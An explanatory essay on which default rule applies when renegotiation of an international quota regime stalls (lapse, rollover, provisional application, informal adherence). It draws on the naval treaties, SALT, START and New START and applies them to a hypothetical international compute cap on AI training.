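# Default Rules When Renegotiation of an International Quota Regime Stalls

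## What a default rule is and why a compute cap would need one

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set emission limits for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. In December 2012 its members agreed on a second set of limits, for 2013 to 2020. Ratification was slow, so the new limits became legally binding only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

Kyoto was a quota regime, meaning an international agreement that limits a quantity and fixes how much of it each party may have or use. The quantity can be tonnes of carbon dioxide, warships, nuclear warheads, bags of coffee, votes in an organisation or tonnes of krill. Quotas become outdated as economies and fleets grow and stocks shrink, so most regimes either expire on a fixed date or come up for revision every few years. A deadlock is the period in which renegotiation has failed to produce an agreement in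 force. This includes both the months when diplomats are still arguing and years like Kyoto's after 2012, when a finished text exists but does not yet bind anybody. The default rule, or default, is whatever applies in the meantime. Some treaties have a clause that sets the default. In others, the general law of treaties determines it, often in a way the negotiators never discussed.

In a hypothetical example, three states share a limit of 100 units, of which A may hold 50, B 30 and C 20. Their treaty ends on 31 December. B's economy has grown, and B wants 40 units, with the extra ten coming from A. The year ends without a new agreement in force.

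### The four defaults

Most of the relevant law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers how states make, change and end treaties. Nearly all its rules on these points apply only if the parties have not agreed otherwise in their own treaty, so a drafter can choose a different default.

The first default is lapse, in which the limits end on a fixed date and nothing replaces them. Under Article 54, a treaty can end in accordance with its own provisions, or at any time if all the parties consent. An expiry date is one of those provisions, so the parties don't have to decide anything when it arrives. Article 70 then releases them from performing the treaty but preserves rights and legal situations that arose under it earlier. The duty to admit inspectors also ends, so inspections stop on the same day as the limits unless a clause continues them.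 From 1 January, A, B and C may each hold as much as they like. Restoring any limit takes a new agreement among all three, so any one of them can block it.

Lapse is harsher than suspension, which Article 57 also permits by consent or under a treaty's own terms. States that suspend a treaty may stop performing it, but Article 72 bars acts that would tend to obstruct its resumption. After a lapse there is no treaty to resume, so a state may build things that would make a new one harder to reach.

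Under a rollover, the previous quotas stay binding until the parties agree on new ones. A keeps 50, B keeps 30, C keeps 20, and inspections continue if the rollover clause covers them. A party that dislikes the old quotas has to act. B, for example, must get the others to agree to new ones or leave. B can use the treaty's withdrawal clause if there is one. If the treaty has no clause on termination or withdrawal, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then B must give at least twelve months' notice. B could also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Economic growth would probably fail the first condition.

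A tightening rollover adds a penalty for delay by shrinking every quota at a preset rate for as long as the deadlock lasts. If the rate were 5 per cent of the original quota a year, A's quota would fall to 47.5 units after one year and 45 after two, and B's would fall to 28.5 and then 27.

Under provisional application, states use the new quotas instead of the old ones by applying an agreed treaty or amendment before enough of them have ratified it to bring it into force. Article 25 allows this if the new text provides for it or the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other way. They may also apply only part of the text, such as the quotas but not yet the inspections. If A, B and C have signed a text giving them 40, 40 and 20 units, they can work to those figures at once. This default doesn't help when the talks themselves have failed, because there is no agreed text to apply.

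Provisional application is weak because it is easy to leave. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, it ends for any state that notifies the others that it does not intend to become a party, and Article 25 sets no notice period. It was long unclear how strongly provisional application binds a state before it leaves. The UN Secretariat's *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention* traces the drafters' change from provisional "entry into force" to provisional "application", and Gómez-Robledo (2018) noted in *The Provisional Application of Treaties* that the legal effects in particular were still not entirely clear. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that had drafted the Convention, took the firmer position, in a guide it completed in 2021, that states must apply the treaty as if it were in force unless they agree otherwise. So a state that exceeds a quota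 it is provisionally applying breaches a legal duty, though it can end that duty by giving notice.

Under the fourth default, informal adherence, governments make political statements that they will keep to limits that no longer bind in law, or never did. A, B and C might announce in December that they will stay within 50, 30 and 20 units respectively for another year. These statements give inspectors no right of entry, so unless the governments arrange visits separately, each relies on its satellites, its intelligence services and whatever the others choose to show it. Any of them can stop adhering at any time without announcing it. Governments use this default because it is quick and needs no legislative vote.

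Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not become a party. A state that has ratified and is waiting for the others has the same duty, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed. This is much less than a duty to respect the quotas. If a state has signed for 40 units and stays at 50 while its parliament deliberates, it has hardly defeated the new treaty's purpose. If it builds up to 90, the others have a good argument that it has. Article 18 does not apply where no one has signed a new text, and it does not revive an old treaty that has expired.

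### Why a signed treaty may not bind for years

Signing, ratification and entry into force are separate events. By signing, a government usually shows that it accepts the text and means to seek approval for it at home. By ratifying, the state later tells the others that it consents to be bound. Article 14 covers the cases in which ratification is necessary, chiefly those where the treaty requires it or where the state's representative signed subject to it. Domestic politics can stop a treaty between signing and ratification. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, and a president can sign one that the Senate never approves.

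A state that has ratified a treaty may still not be bound by it, because entry into force, the moment at which the treaty becomes legally binding, may depend on other states. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the negotiators set the date and conditions. If they set none, the treaty takes effect once all the negotiating states have consented, so any one of them can block it. Large treaties therefore tend to set a threshold, such as a number of ratifications or a share of the world's emissions. The Vienna Convention itself needed 35 states to join. The conference adopted it in May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, but treats many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

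Quotas are also hard to amend because, under Article 40, an amending agreement does not bind an existing party that does not join it, and the old treaty still governs relations between that party and the rest. If B and C ratify the 40–40–20 division and A does not, B and C owe each other the new figures but still owe A the old ones, so B cannot use its extra ten units without breaching its duty to A. Some regimes deal with this with a clause that lets a set majority bind all members, while others wait until every member has ratified.

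### The total, its division and verification

At least three parts of a quota regime can each have their own default: the total limit (100 units), the division of that total among the parties (50, 30 and 20), and verification, meaning the inspections, data exchanges and monitoring that parties use to check that others keep to the limits. The Convention lets parties write separate terms for separate clauses, so a treaty need not expire or survive as a whole, and the results differ a good deal depending on the terms.

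If the total rolls over but the division lapses, the three states are still allowed to hold 100 units between them, but none has a right to a particular share. Each has reason to take as much as it can before the others do. The states may stay within the total for a while, but one that had planned to use its 20 units slowly can find that the others have taken them, and next year's negotiation over shares starts from the amounts each state has taken.

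If the limits roll over and verification lapses, A, B and C are all still bound, but none can be sure that the others are complying. Outside monitoring may partly replace verification for objects as big as warships, but it works less well for things that fit in a warehouse. The limits could instead end while data exchanges and inspections continue. This combination is less familiar, but each state would know what the others were building and would not need to plan for the worst case. However, governments would have to open their sites without getting any restraint in return, which is hard to justify domestically.

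### What a compute cap would limit

Compute is the computing power that goes into training and running AI systems. One can count it in operations or in chips. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and training a large model takes so many of them that the totals appear as powers of ten. Chips are the specialised processors that carry out the operations. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into equivalents of one well-known model, Nvidia's H100. The two measures are related by time:

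operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

An H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in a training run. At that rate, a thousand of them would need 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, and sixteen would need about five years.

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on compute, and it can take two forms. One is a ceiling on the size of a single training run. The clearest published example is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. This ceiling is low enough that it would have prohibited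 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, by the figures the paper cites. To make the ceiling checkable, the draft would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The five-year figure above gives some idea why a number that small might be tolerable.

The other form is a worldwide total of so many million H100-equivalents, of which the United States may hold one share, China another and everyone else the rest. It resembles the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and leads to the same quarrels, because a larger share for one state means a smaller share for another. A ceiling on single runs is the same for everybody, so the parties could deadlock only over its level and its verification. It still favors countries with better algorithms, because they get a more capable system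 out of the same number of operations.

Either form would need revising often. Scher and colleagues note that the capability of models trained with a given amount of compute increases rapidly over time, and they expect the parties to change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. If, for example, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a ceiling left unchanged through a three-year deadlock would end up allowing systems that would have taken eight times the permitted compute at the start. A rollover, which looks like the cautious choice for warships or warheads, would therefore loosen a compute ceiling in practice.

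A lapse would undo the cap even faster. When a naval treaty expired, a government that wanted a bigger fleet had to spend years building ships. A government with 100,000 H100s in a data centre already has the hardware it needs. At the rate used above, and ignoring the efficiency lost by splitting a job across so many chips, they could perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours. A cap on total holdings would fail more slowly, because new chips and power supplies take time, though a state could order them before the cap expired. These are reasons to settle the default when the parties negotiate the cap itself. Once talks deadlock, they will know which of them a given default favours.

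### Where matters stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no compute cap is in force, and no government is known to be negotiating one. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. The United States and China, without which a cap would make little sense, have so far only agreed to talk.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 but reached no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' statements nearly match, as quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both say the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and both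 put the next exchange in November. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Neither statement mentions any limits. In mid-November, it was unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

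When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without saying what these were. China's official readout had one line on the subject, which Thorbecke (2026) found thin in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*. The most definite result came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. This is a political statement about the use of AI and specifies no quantity.

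Washington restricts Chinese compute unilaterally. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in the same week the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing time. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. These export controls are not a quota regime, because China has not agreed to them, they do not limit American holdings, and Washington can change them whenever it likes. They would still affect talks on a cap, since a government that can slow its rival's purchases without a treaty has less need for one.

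At their September summit, the two countries extended their trade truce, which was about to run out, by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Its future now seems to depend on a further meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Unlike a compute cap, a tariff truce doesn't divide a fixed quantity, but the two governments still chose a short extension of existing terms when they had not settled on new ones. A compute cap with an end date could easily end up being extended the same way, a few months at a time.

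### Who can afford to wait

The historical cases can test the idea that a party that likes the default has little reason to hurry. In the three-state example, a rollover lets A hold 50 units while the talks last and 40 once they succeed, so A has a reason to find fault with drafts, and B has to offer A something to get its signature. Under a lapse, the advantage passes to whichever state can build fastest without limits, which may well be B. Under a tightening rollover, all three lose something each year, though a state with units to spare will feel it least. If the idea is right, deadlocks should last longest where the default suits a party whose consent is necessary, and changing the default should change who makes the concessions. The idea would be weaker if favoured parties regularly hurried to settle anyway, for example because they needed the inspections or feared that the others would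 walk out, or if talks stalled just as long when the default suited nobody.

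## Warship and missile limits that reached their end dates, 1936 to 2011

### The naval treaties

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s used a rollover for battleships and a lapse for most smaller warships, and both defaults came due on 31 December 1936. The rollover was in the Washington Naval Treaty, which five powers signed in February 1922 to stop a building race after the First World War. It gave each of them a ceiling on the total tonnage of its capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and another for its aircraft carriers. These figures are from the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924):

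| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, and France and Italy about 1.7 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few listed exceptions, no power could start building one until November 1931. The treaty had no inspectors, but each power had to report the dimensions and building dates of its replacement ships to the others, and a battleship is hard to hide during the years it takes to build.

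France and Japan disliked their shares from the start. When France ratified, it declared that the ratios did not reflect the powers' maritime interests and could not be extended to other kinds of ship. Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. In return, the United States and Britain agreed in Article XIX not to add fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, which made it easier for a smaller Japanese fleet to dominate its home waters.

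Article XXIII barred any party from leaving before 31 December 1936, though a party at war could suspend most of its obligations. If no party gave notice of termination by the end of 1934, the limits would automatically continue past 1936 until two years after one did. Any party could give notice without stating a reason. A single notice ended the treaty for all five powers, and they had to hold a conference within a year of the notice.

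Any one of the five parties could stop the treaty from rolling over, and it would then lapse for all of them. Britain and the United States would therefore never have to stay within their quotas while Japan built freely, but they also could not keep the quotas between themselves without a new treaty.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan, and postponed most new battleships until 1937. Under Article 23 (National Library of New Zealand copy), most of the treaty expired on 31 December 1936 without any party having to give notice. The clauses on aircraft carriers were to last as long as the Washington Treaty, and Part IV, on how submarines may attack merchant ships, had no time limit. The parties also agreed to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement. If nobody had given notice under the Washington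 Treaty, Japan would have started 1937 with limits on its battleships and carriers but none on its cruisers.

In preliminary talks in London in late 1934, Japan demanded parity, proposing a common upper limit on total tonnage in place of the ratio. The American and British negotiators refused, arguing that their fleets had to cover more than one ocean, so equal totals would leave Japan superior in the western Pacific. Japan gave notice of termination on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Time magazine reported that everybody had long expected the notice. The conference that the treaties required opened in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out in January 1936 after the other delegations again rejected parity.

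As a result, the rollover never operated. The battleship quotas lasted from August 1923 to December 1936, but that was the minimum term, during which no party had a right to leave. Japan used the exit clause to leave on the first date when the rollover could have kept an unwilling party inside the limits. It didn't have to offer the other parties anything for its release. It only had to wait two years and give up the protection of Article XIX.

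Japan's withdrawal is only one case, but it supports the claim that a rollover binds a party only as far as the exit clause allows. A rollover without an exit clause might not have held Japan either. The Treaty of Versailles set no end date for Germany's arms limits and gave Germany no right to withdraw from them, yet Hitler repudiated them in March 1935. The terms of an exit clause matter for a party that obeys the law, but they make little difference to one that is ready to break the treaty.

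### What the navies built

The United States, Britain and France signed a narrower treaty in March 1936. It set no ceilings on total tonnage, and so no national shares, but it kept limits on the size and guns of each ship, listed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, and a duty to notify the other parties before laying a new ship's keel. Article 27 kept these terms in force until the end of 1942, according to a copy at the National Library of New Zealand. The three powers could still agree on ship design and information sharing after they had given up on dividing total tonnage.

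Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the old limits expired, and three more by the end of July. In October the United States began its first battleship in sixteen years. In November Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns, and in March 1938 a sister ship. Japan refused to tell the others what it was building. They suspected ships above 35,000 tons and in June 1938 raised their own limit to 45,000. By July 1940 the US Congress had authorised another 1,325,000 tons of warships, but Germany's recent defeat of France explains that figure better than the end of a treaty does.

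The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a think-tank commentary, uses this history to argue against binding limits on AI. It describes Japan as leaving in 1934 and building without restriction while its former partners stayed constrained. Under Article XXIII, however, Japan's 1934 notice released all five powers on the same day two years later, and Japan did not lay down the *Yamato* until ten months after that. The argument is stronger for the period after 1936, when Britain, France and the United States chose to accept limits on ship size that Japan had refused. It also has some force for the years before the notice because, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, several parties had by then broken the treaty in spirit or outright.

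The two years' notice gave the other navies time to plan. The *Yamato* took four years to build and entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice. A notice period is useful only in proportion to the time needed to build what the treaty limits, which is why Finke recommends just four months for a limit on AI training.

Japan chose a naval race without limits even though it could not build the fastest. In 1941 its naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength that year to about 30 per cent in 1944. The treaty ratio of 60 per cent would have been better for Japan. A drafter therefore can't assume that only the strongest builder will want the limits to end, since a government may prefer a lapse because it resents its share or misjudges its rival.

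### The SALT limits after 1977

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an Interim Agreement on nuclear missiles, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. It froze the number of launchers, the underground silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), which reproduces the text with a commentary, lists 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine launchers for the United States, a total of 1,710. It lists an estimated 1,618 and 740 for the Soviet Union, a total of 2,358. The United States could increase its submarine launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union to 950, but only by dismantling the same number of older launchers.

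The United States accepted the lower total because it had more warheads and had begun putting several on a single missile, and because the agreement did not count bombers. Even so, Congress passed a resolution in September 1972 asking the president to seek equal limits in any future treaty.

Under Article VIII, the agreement would lapse by default after five years unless a more complete agreement replaced it earlier. Article VII obliged both sides to keep negotiating. The American delegation tried to attach a consequence to failure by declaring that the lack of a fuller agreement within five years could justify American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the two leaders signed on the same day to limit defences against missiles. The five years passed without a fuller agreement, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002.

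At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev planned for a new agreement to take over when the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977. They expected to finish the text in 1975, according to the joint statement in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*, but they did not. As the 3 October expiry date approached, the two governments chose to keep observing the Interim Agreement informally. The United States announced on 23 September that it would continue to honour the agreement during the SALT II talks if the Soviet Union did the same, and the Soviet Union made a similar announcement on 25 September, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*.

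A formal extension would have been slower and might have required a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Implications of Extending the SALT I Interim Agreement* (1977) examined whether an extension would be legal and whether Congress had to approve it. Two separate statements avoided the problem because they created no legal agreement between the governments. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997) listed such reciprocal unilateral measures among the ways to carry out arms control when legislatures block ratification, but did not consider them a replacement for treaties.

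The two governments had made a similar arrangement in 1972. In the weeks before they signed the Interim Agreement, the Soviet delegate said his side was prepared to observe it from the date of signature. The Americans accepted, on the understanding that the arrangement would end if either side gave notice that it did not intend to ratify or approve the agreement. The arrangement covered the four months between signature and entry into force in October.

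In 1977 each side had something to gain from keeping to the old limits during the talks. The Soviet Union kept its larger number of launchers, and the United States protected a negotiation that it expected to go well. In testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators that the new treaty would require the Soviet Union to dismantle about 300 missiles and bombers, while American programmes could go ahead as planned. He expected higher defence spending and a less safe world if SALT failed.

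### Observing a treaty that never entered into force

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*), with lower ceilings within that total for weapons that could carry several warheads. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never approved the treaty. In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan, who had called the treaty "fatally flawed" during the 1980 campaign, pledged in May 1982 to do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

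So for several years both governments kept to the limits of one agreement that had expired and another, SALT II, that had never entered into force. But the Soviet Union did not carry out the dismantling that Vance had promised the senators. It stayed at roughly the 2,500 launchers and bombers it had in 1979, because the duty to cut down to 2,400 depended on SALT II entering into force.

Neither side had inspectors on the other's territory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that they relied on satellite images. Each side could count most of what the agreements limited this way, because silos are fixed and take a long time to dig, and missile submarines are visible in the yards that build or dismantle them. Article V of the Interim Agreement barred each side from interfering with the other's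 satellites and from deliberately hiding things from them.

These duties expired with the agreement in 1977, but the ABM Treaty, which had no end date, imposed matching duties for its own limits. It had also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed compliance complaints. The two governments could therefore keep using the same satellites and the Commission after the limits on offensive missiles had lapsed.

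SALT II was easy to adhere to for the first few years because its ceilings were high. In a 1986 statement (Reagan Library), Reagan complained that the treaty allowed each side 820 land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, although in 1979 the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600. Because the treaty limited launchers rather than warheads, the Soviet Union had been able to increase its ballistic missile warheads from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 within its terms. The New Republic's *Why to Comply* put the American increase since 1979 at about 2,000 warheads, and noted that the United States first reached a SALT II limit in 1985.

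In 1985 the US Navy was about to launch its seventh Trident submarine, whose 24 multiple-warhead missiles would have pushed the American total over a SALT II ceiling. Reagan decided in June to dismantle an older Poseidon submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, to make room. In announcing this, he said he would make later decisions "on a case-by-case basis", depending on Soviet behaviour (Reagan Library, 1985). *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed continuing this policy and argued that Reagan was entitled to let the agreement expire or to respond in proportion to Soviet violations. Even if the Senate had approved SALT II, it would have ended on 31 December 1985.

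### How the compliance disputes ended it

The most serious dispute was over a Soviet mobile missile that the United States called the SS-25. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based missile, and Reagan maintained that the SS-25 was a second. The Soviet government replied that it was an old missile, the SS-13, being modernised as the treaty allowed, and that the accusation was a pretext for building new American missiles (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*).

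Satellite photographs could not settle whether a missile was a new type. SALT II defined a new type by how it differed from the old one in measurements such as length, launch weight and the weight it could lift. Some of these show up best in telemetry, the radio data a missile sends back during a test flight, and the Soviet Union encrypted nearly all of it. Nobody could rule on the dispute either, because the Standing Consultative Commission consisted of the two parties to it.

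In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits, and that it would exceed them when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles. SALT II set a combined ceiling of 1,320 on these bombers and multiple-warhead missiles, and the 131st bomber would put the American total over that ceiling. The Soviet Union asked for a special session of the commission, which met in July without result. The air force deployed the bomber on 28 November 1986, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, in which Reagan called the pattern of Soviet non-compliance the primary reason for the decision.

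Soviet non-compliance probably wasn't the whole reason, because adherence was also starting to constrain the United States. In a 1986 paper published by the U.S. State Department, the White House calculated that without further submarine retirements the country would also reach the old SALT I limit on submarine missiles in mid-1989. It found that the Soviet Union had unambiguously violated SALT I on one issue, its use of facilities at former missile sites. By Reagan's own figures, the Soviet Union was just within the ceilings on multiple-warhead launchers. Limits that could be checked by counting from satellites had held up fairly well, and the trouble came from rules about the type of missile on the launcher.

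Neither side rushed to build after the policy ended. Reagan promised not to deploy more missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, as long as the threat did not change significantly. Moscow announced in December that it would keep to the limits for the time being. The two governments continued negotiating and signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991.

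### Fourteen months between START I and New START

START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, under agreed counting rules. Unlike the SALT agreements, it allowed inspections of missile bases, and American monitors were stationed permanently at the gates of a Russian missile factory in Votkinsk. It entered into force on 5 December 1994 for fifteen years. The parties could extend it for five more years, but only by agreement, so the default was again expiry.

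Neither government wanted a plain extension. Russia resented the monitors at Votkinsk and the special restrictions on its mobile missiles. According to Sokov's *End of New START* (2026), the George W. Bush administration showed no interest in arms control. Negotiations on a successor began only in the summer of 2009, after Obama took office, and were unfinished when START I expired on 5 December.

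The day before, Obama and President Medvedev issued a joint statement. They committed "as a matter of principle" to keep working together "in the spirit of" START after it expired, and said they intended to bring a new treaty into force as soon as possible. Their statement was vaguer than those of 1977 because it contained no figures and no commitment to observe any particular article.

Inspections stopped, the monitors left Votkinsk, and the treaty's regular exchanges of data and telemetry ended. Each side could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was still in force and limited each country to 2,200 deployed warheads. But it had no verification of its own, and the parties only had to meet its limit on 31 December 2012, the day it was due to expire.

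Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. A part of its protocol provided for provisional application of some clauses from that day, but inspections had to wait for entry into force. The US Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, the Russian parliament followed in January, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Inspectors went back to work in April, after sixteen months away. (New START itself expired in February 2026.)

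Informal adherence plausibly requires that both sides want the limits and can check them, but checking mattered more in one of the two gaps than in the other. The SALT limits lasted nine years with only satellites to check them. They broke down over something satellites could not settle, at about the time one side began to find them a burden. In 2009 the two governments lost most of their means of checking at once, with little effect. One reason is that the limits were slack. In mid-2009 the United States had 1,188 missiles and bombers by START's counting rules and Russia had 809, while each was allowed 1,600. A government would have needed years of production to gain anything by cheating, and each expected inspectors to return well before then. Poor checking seems to become dangerous when one party could gain an advantage faster than the other would notice.

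The lapse suited neither side, because each lost sight of the other's forces, and Sokov writes that they concluded New START in record time. This is consistent with the idea that deadlocks last longest when the default favours one side. But Sokov also attributes the treaty's modest scope to the hurry. The negotiators restored verification and data exchange, agreed on largely symbolic reductions, and left the harder questions for a later treaty that was never concluded.

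## The expiry of New START in February 2026

New START, which the United States and Russia had signed in 2010 as a stopgap, was the last treaty limiting either country's nuclear weapons when it expired on 5 February 2026. It covered strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each country can strike the other's territory. Each side could have:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
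- 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not

FAS's *The Aftermath* explains that the limit of 800 guarded against sudden expansion. Without it, a country with hundreds of empty silos and submarine tubes could have filled them and passed 700 fairly quickly. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range tactical nuclear weapons, of which Russia has more. *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, an analysis from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, puts the total active stockpiles at about 3,700 American and 4,300 Russian warheads. Both countries therefore had plenty of spare warheads to exceed 1,550.

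### Why the treaty could only lapse

New START was to last ten years from February 2011, and the parties could agree to extend it once, by up to five years. They nearly let it expire in 2021. In late 2020 the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, and about two weeks later he and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend the treaty by the full five years.

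The treaty's only extension had already been used. Sokov writes that keeping the treaty in force after February 2026 would probably have required the two governments to ratify it again, and that there was little prospect of a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. The treaty had no rollover clause, and provisional application couldn't help because the parties had no new text to apply and were not negotiating one. The limits would therefore end on the fixed date without any further decision. Unless the Senate acted, the two governments could observe them only informally, as they had done with SALT II in the 1980s.

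### Inspections stopped six years before the limits ended

In 2020 the two governments agreed to pause on-site inspections because of COVID-19. The United States proposed restarting them in 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Isachenkov and Keaten 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*). But Moscow promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. A month later it stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). In June 2023 the United States suspended its own part in verification and also promised to keep to the limits.

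Washington objected that the treaty did not provide for suspension. According to Sokov, Russia relied on Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which it read as allowing suspension unless a treaty forbids it. This is hard to reconcile with the Convention's text. Article 72 deals only with the consequences of a suspension, and Russia's suspension did not meet the conditions in Article 57. A serious American breach would have given Russia a better argument, because Article 60 makes such a breach a separate ground for suspension.

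In its last three years, New START had limits but no verification. CISAC judged that satellites could still check the limits of 700 and 800 on missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but the warhead limit was much harder to monitor. In September 2022, when both countries last declared their numbers, Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States had 1,420. The US State Department later found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. For 2024, however, it reported that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Inspections might have settled the question, because the treaty allowed inspectors to count the warheads on a missile of their choice.

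Sokov considers the loss of verification in 2023 the most serious damage, which the expiry only made permanent.

### Putin's offer and the American replies

On 22 September 2025 Putin told Russia's Security Council that Russia was prepared to observe the treaty's central numerical limits for one year after it expired, if the United States "acts in a similar spirit". Liang (2025), in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, points out that he did not ask for a signed agreement or even an American announcement. But he said the arrangement would not be viable if the United States took steps that upset the balance of deterrence, for example by preparing to put missile interceptors in space. Russia would decide after that year whether to continue. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges, so it would have prolonged the situation that had existed since 2023, with political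 promises replacing legal duties.

The first American reactions were friendly. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the offer sounded "pretty good", and on 5 October Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me". In July he had said that removing nuclear restrictions was a big problem for the world and that his administration was starting to work on it. By January he seemed to have lost interest. *Trump on New START* (Kimball, 2026) reports that he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires," and promised a better agreement that would probably include "a couple of other players". In the same interview he said he would make a deal with Russia without China, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). On 4 February, the day before the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry confirmed that it had received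 no formal reply.

### The reported six-month understanding

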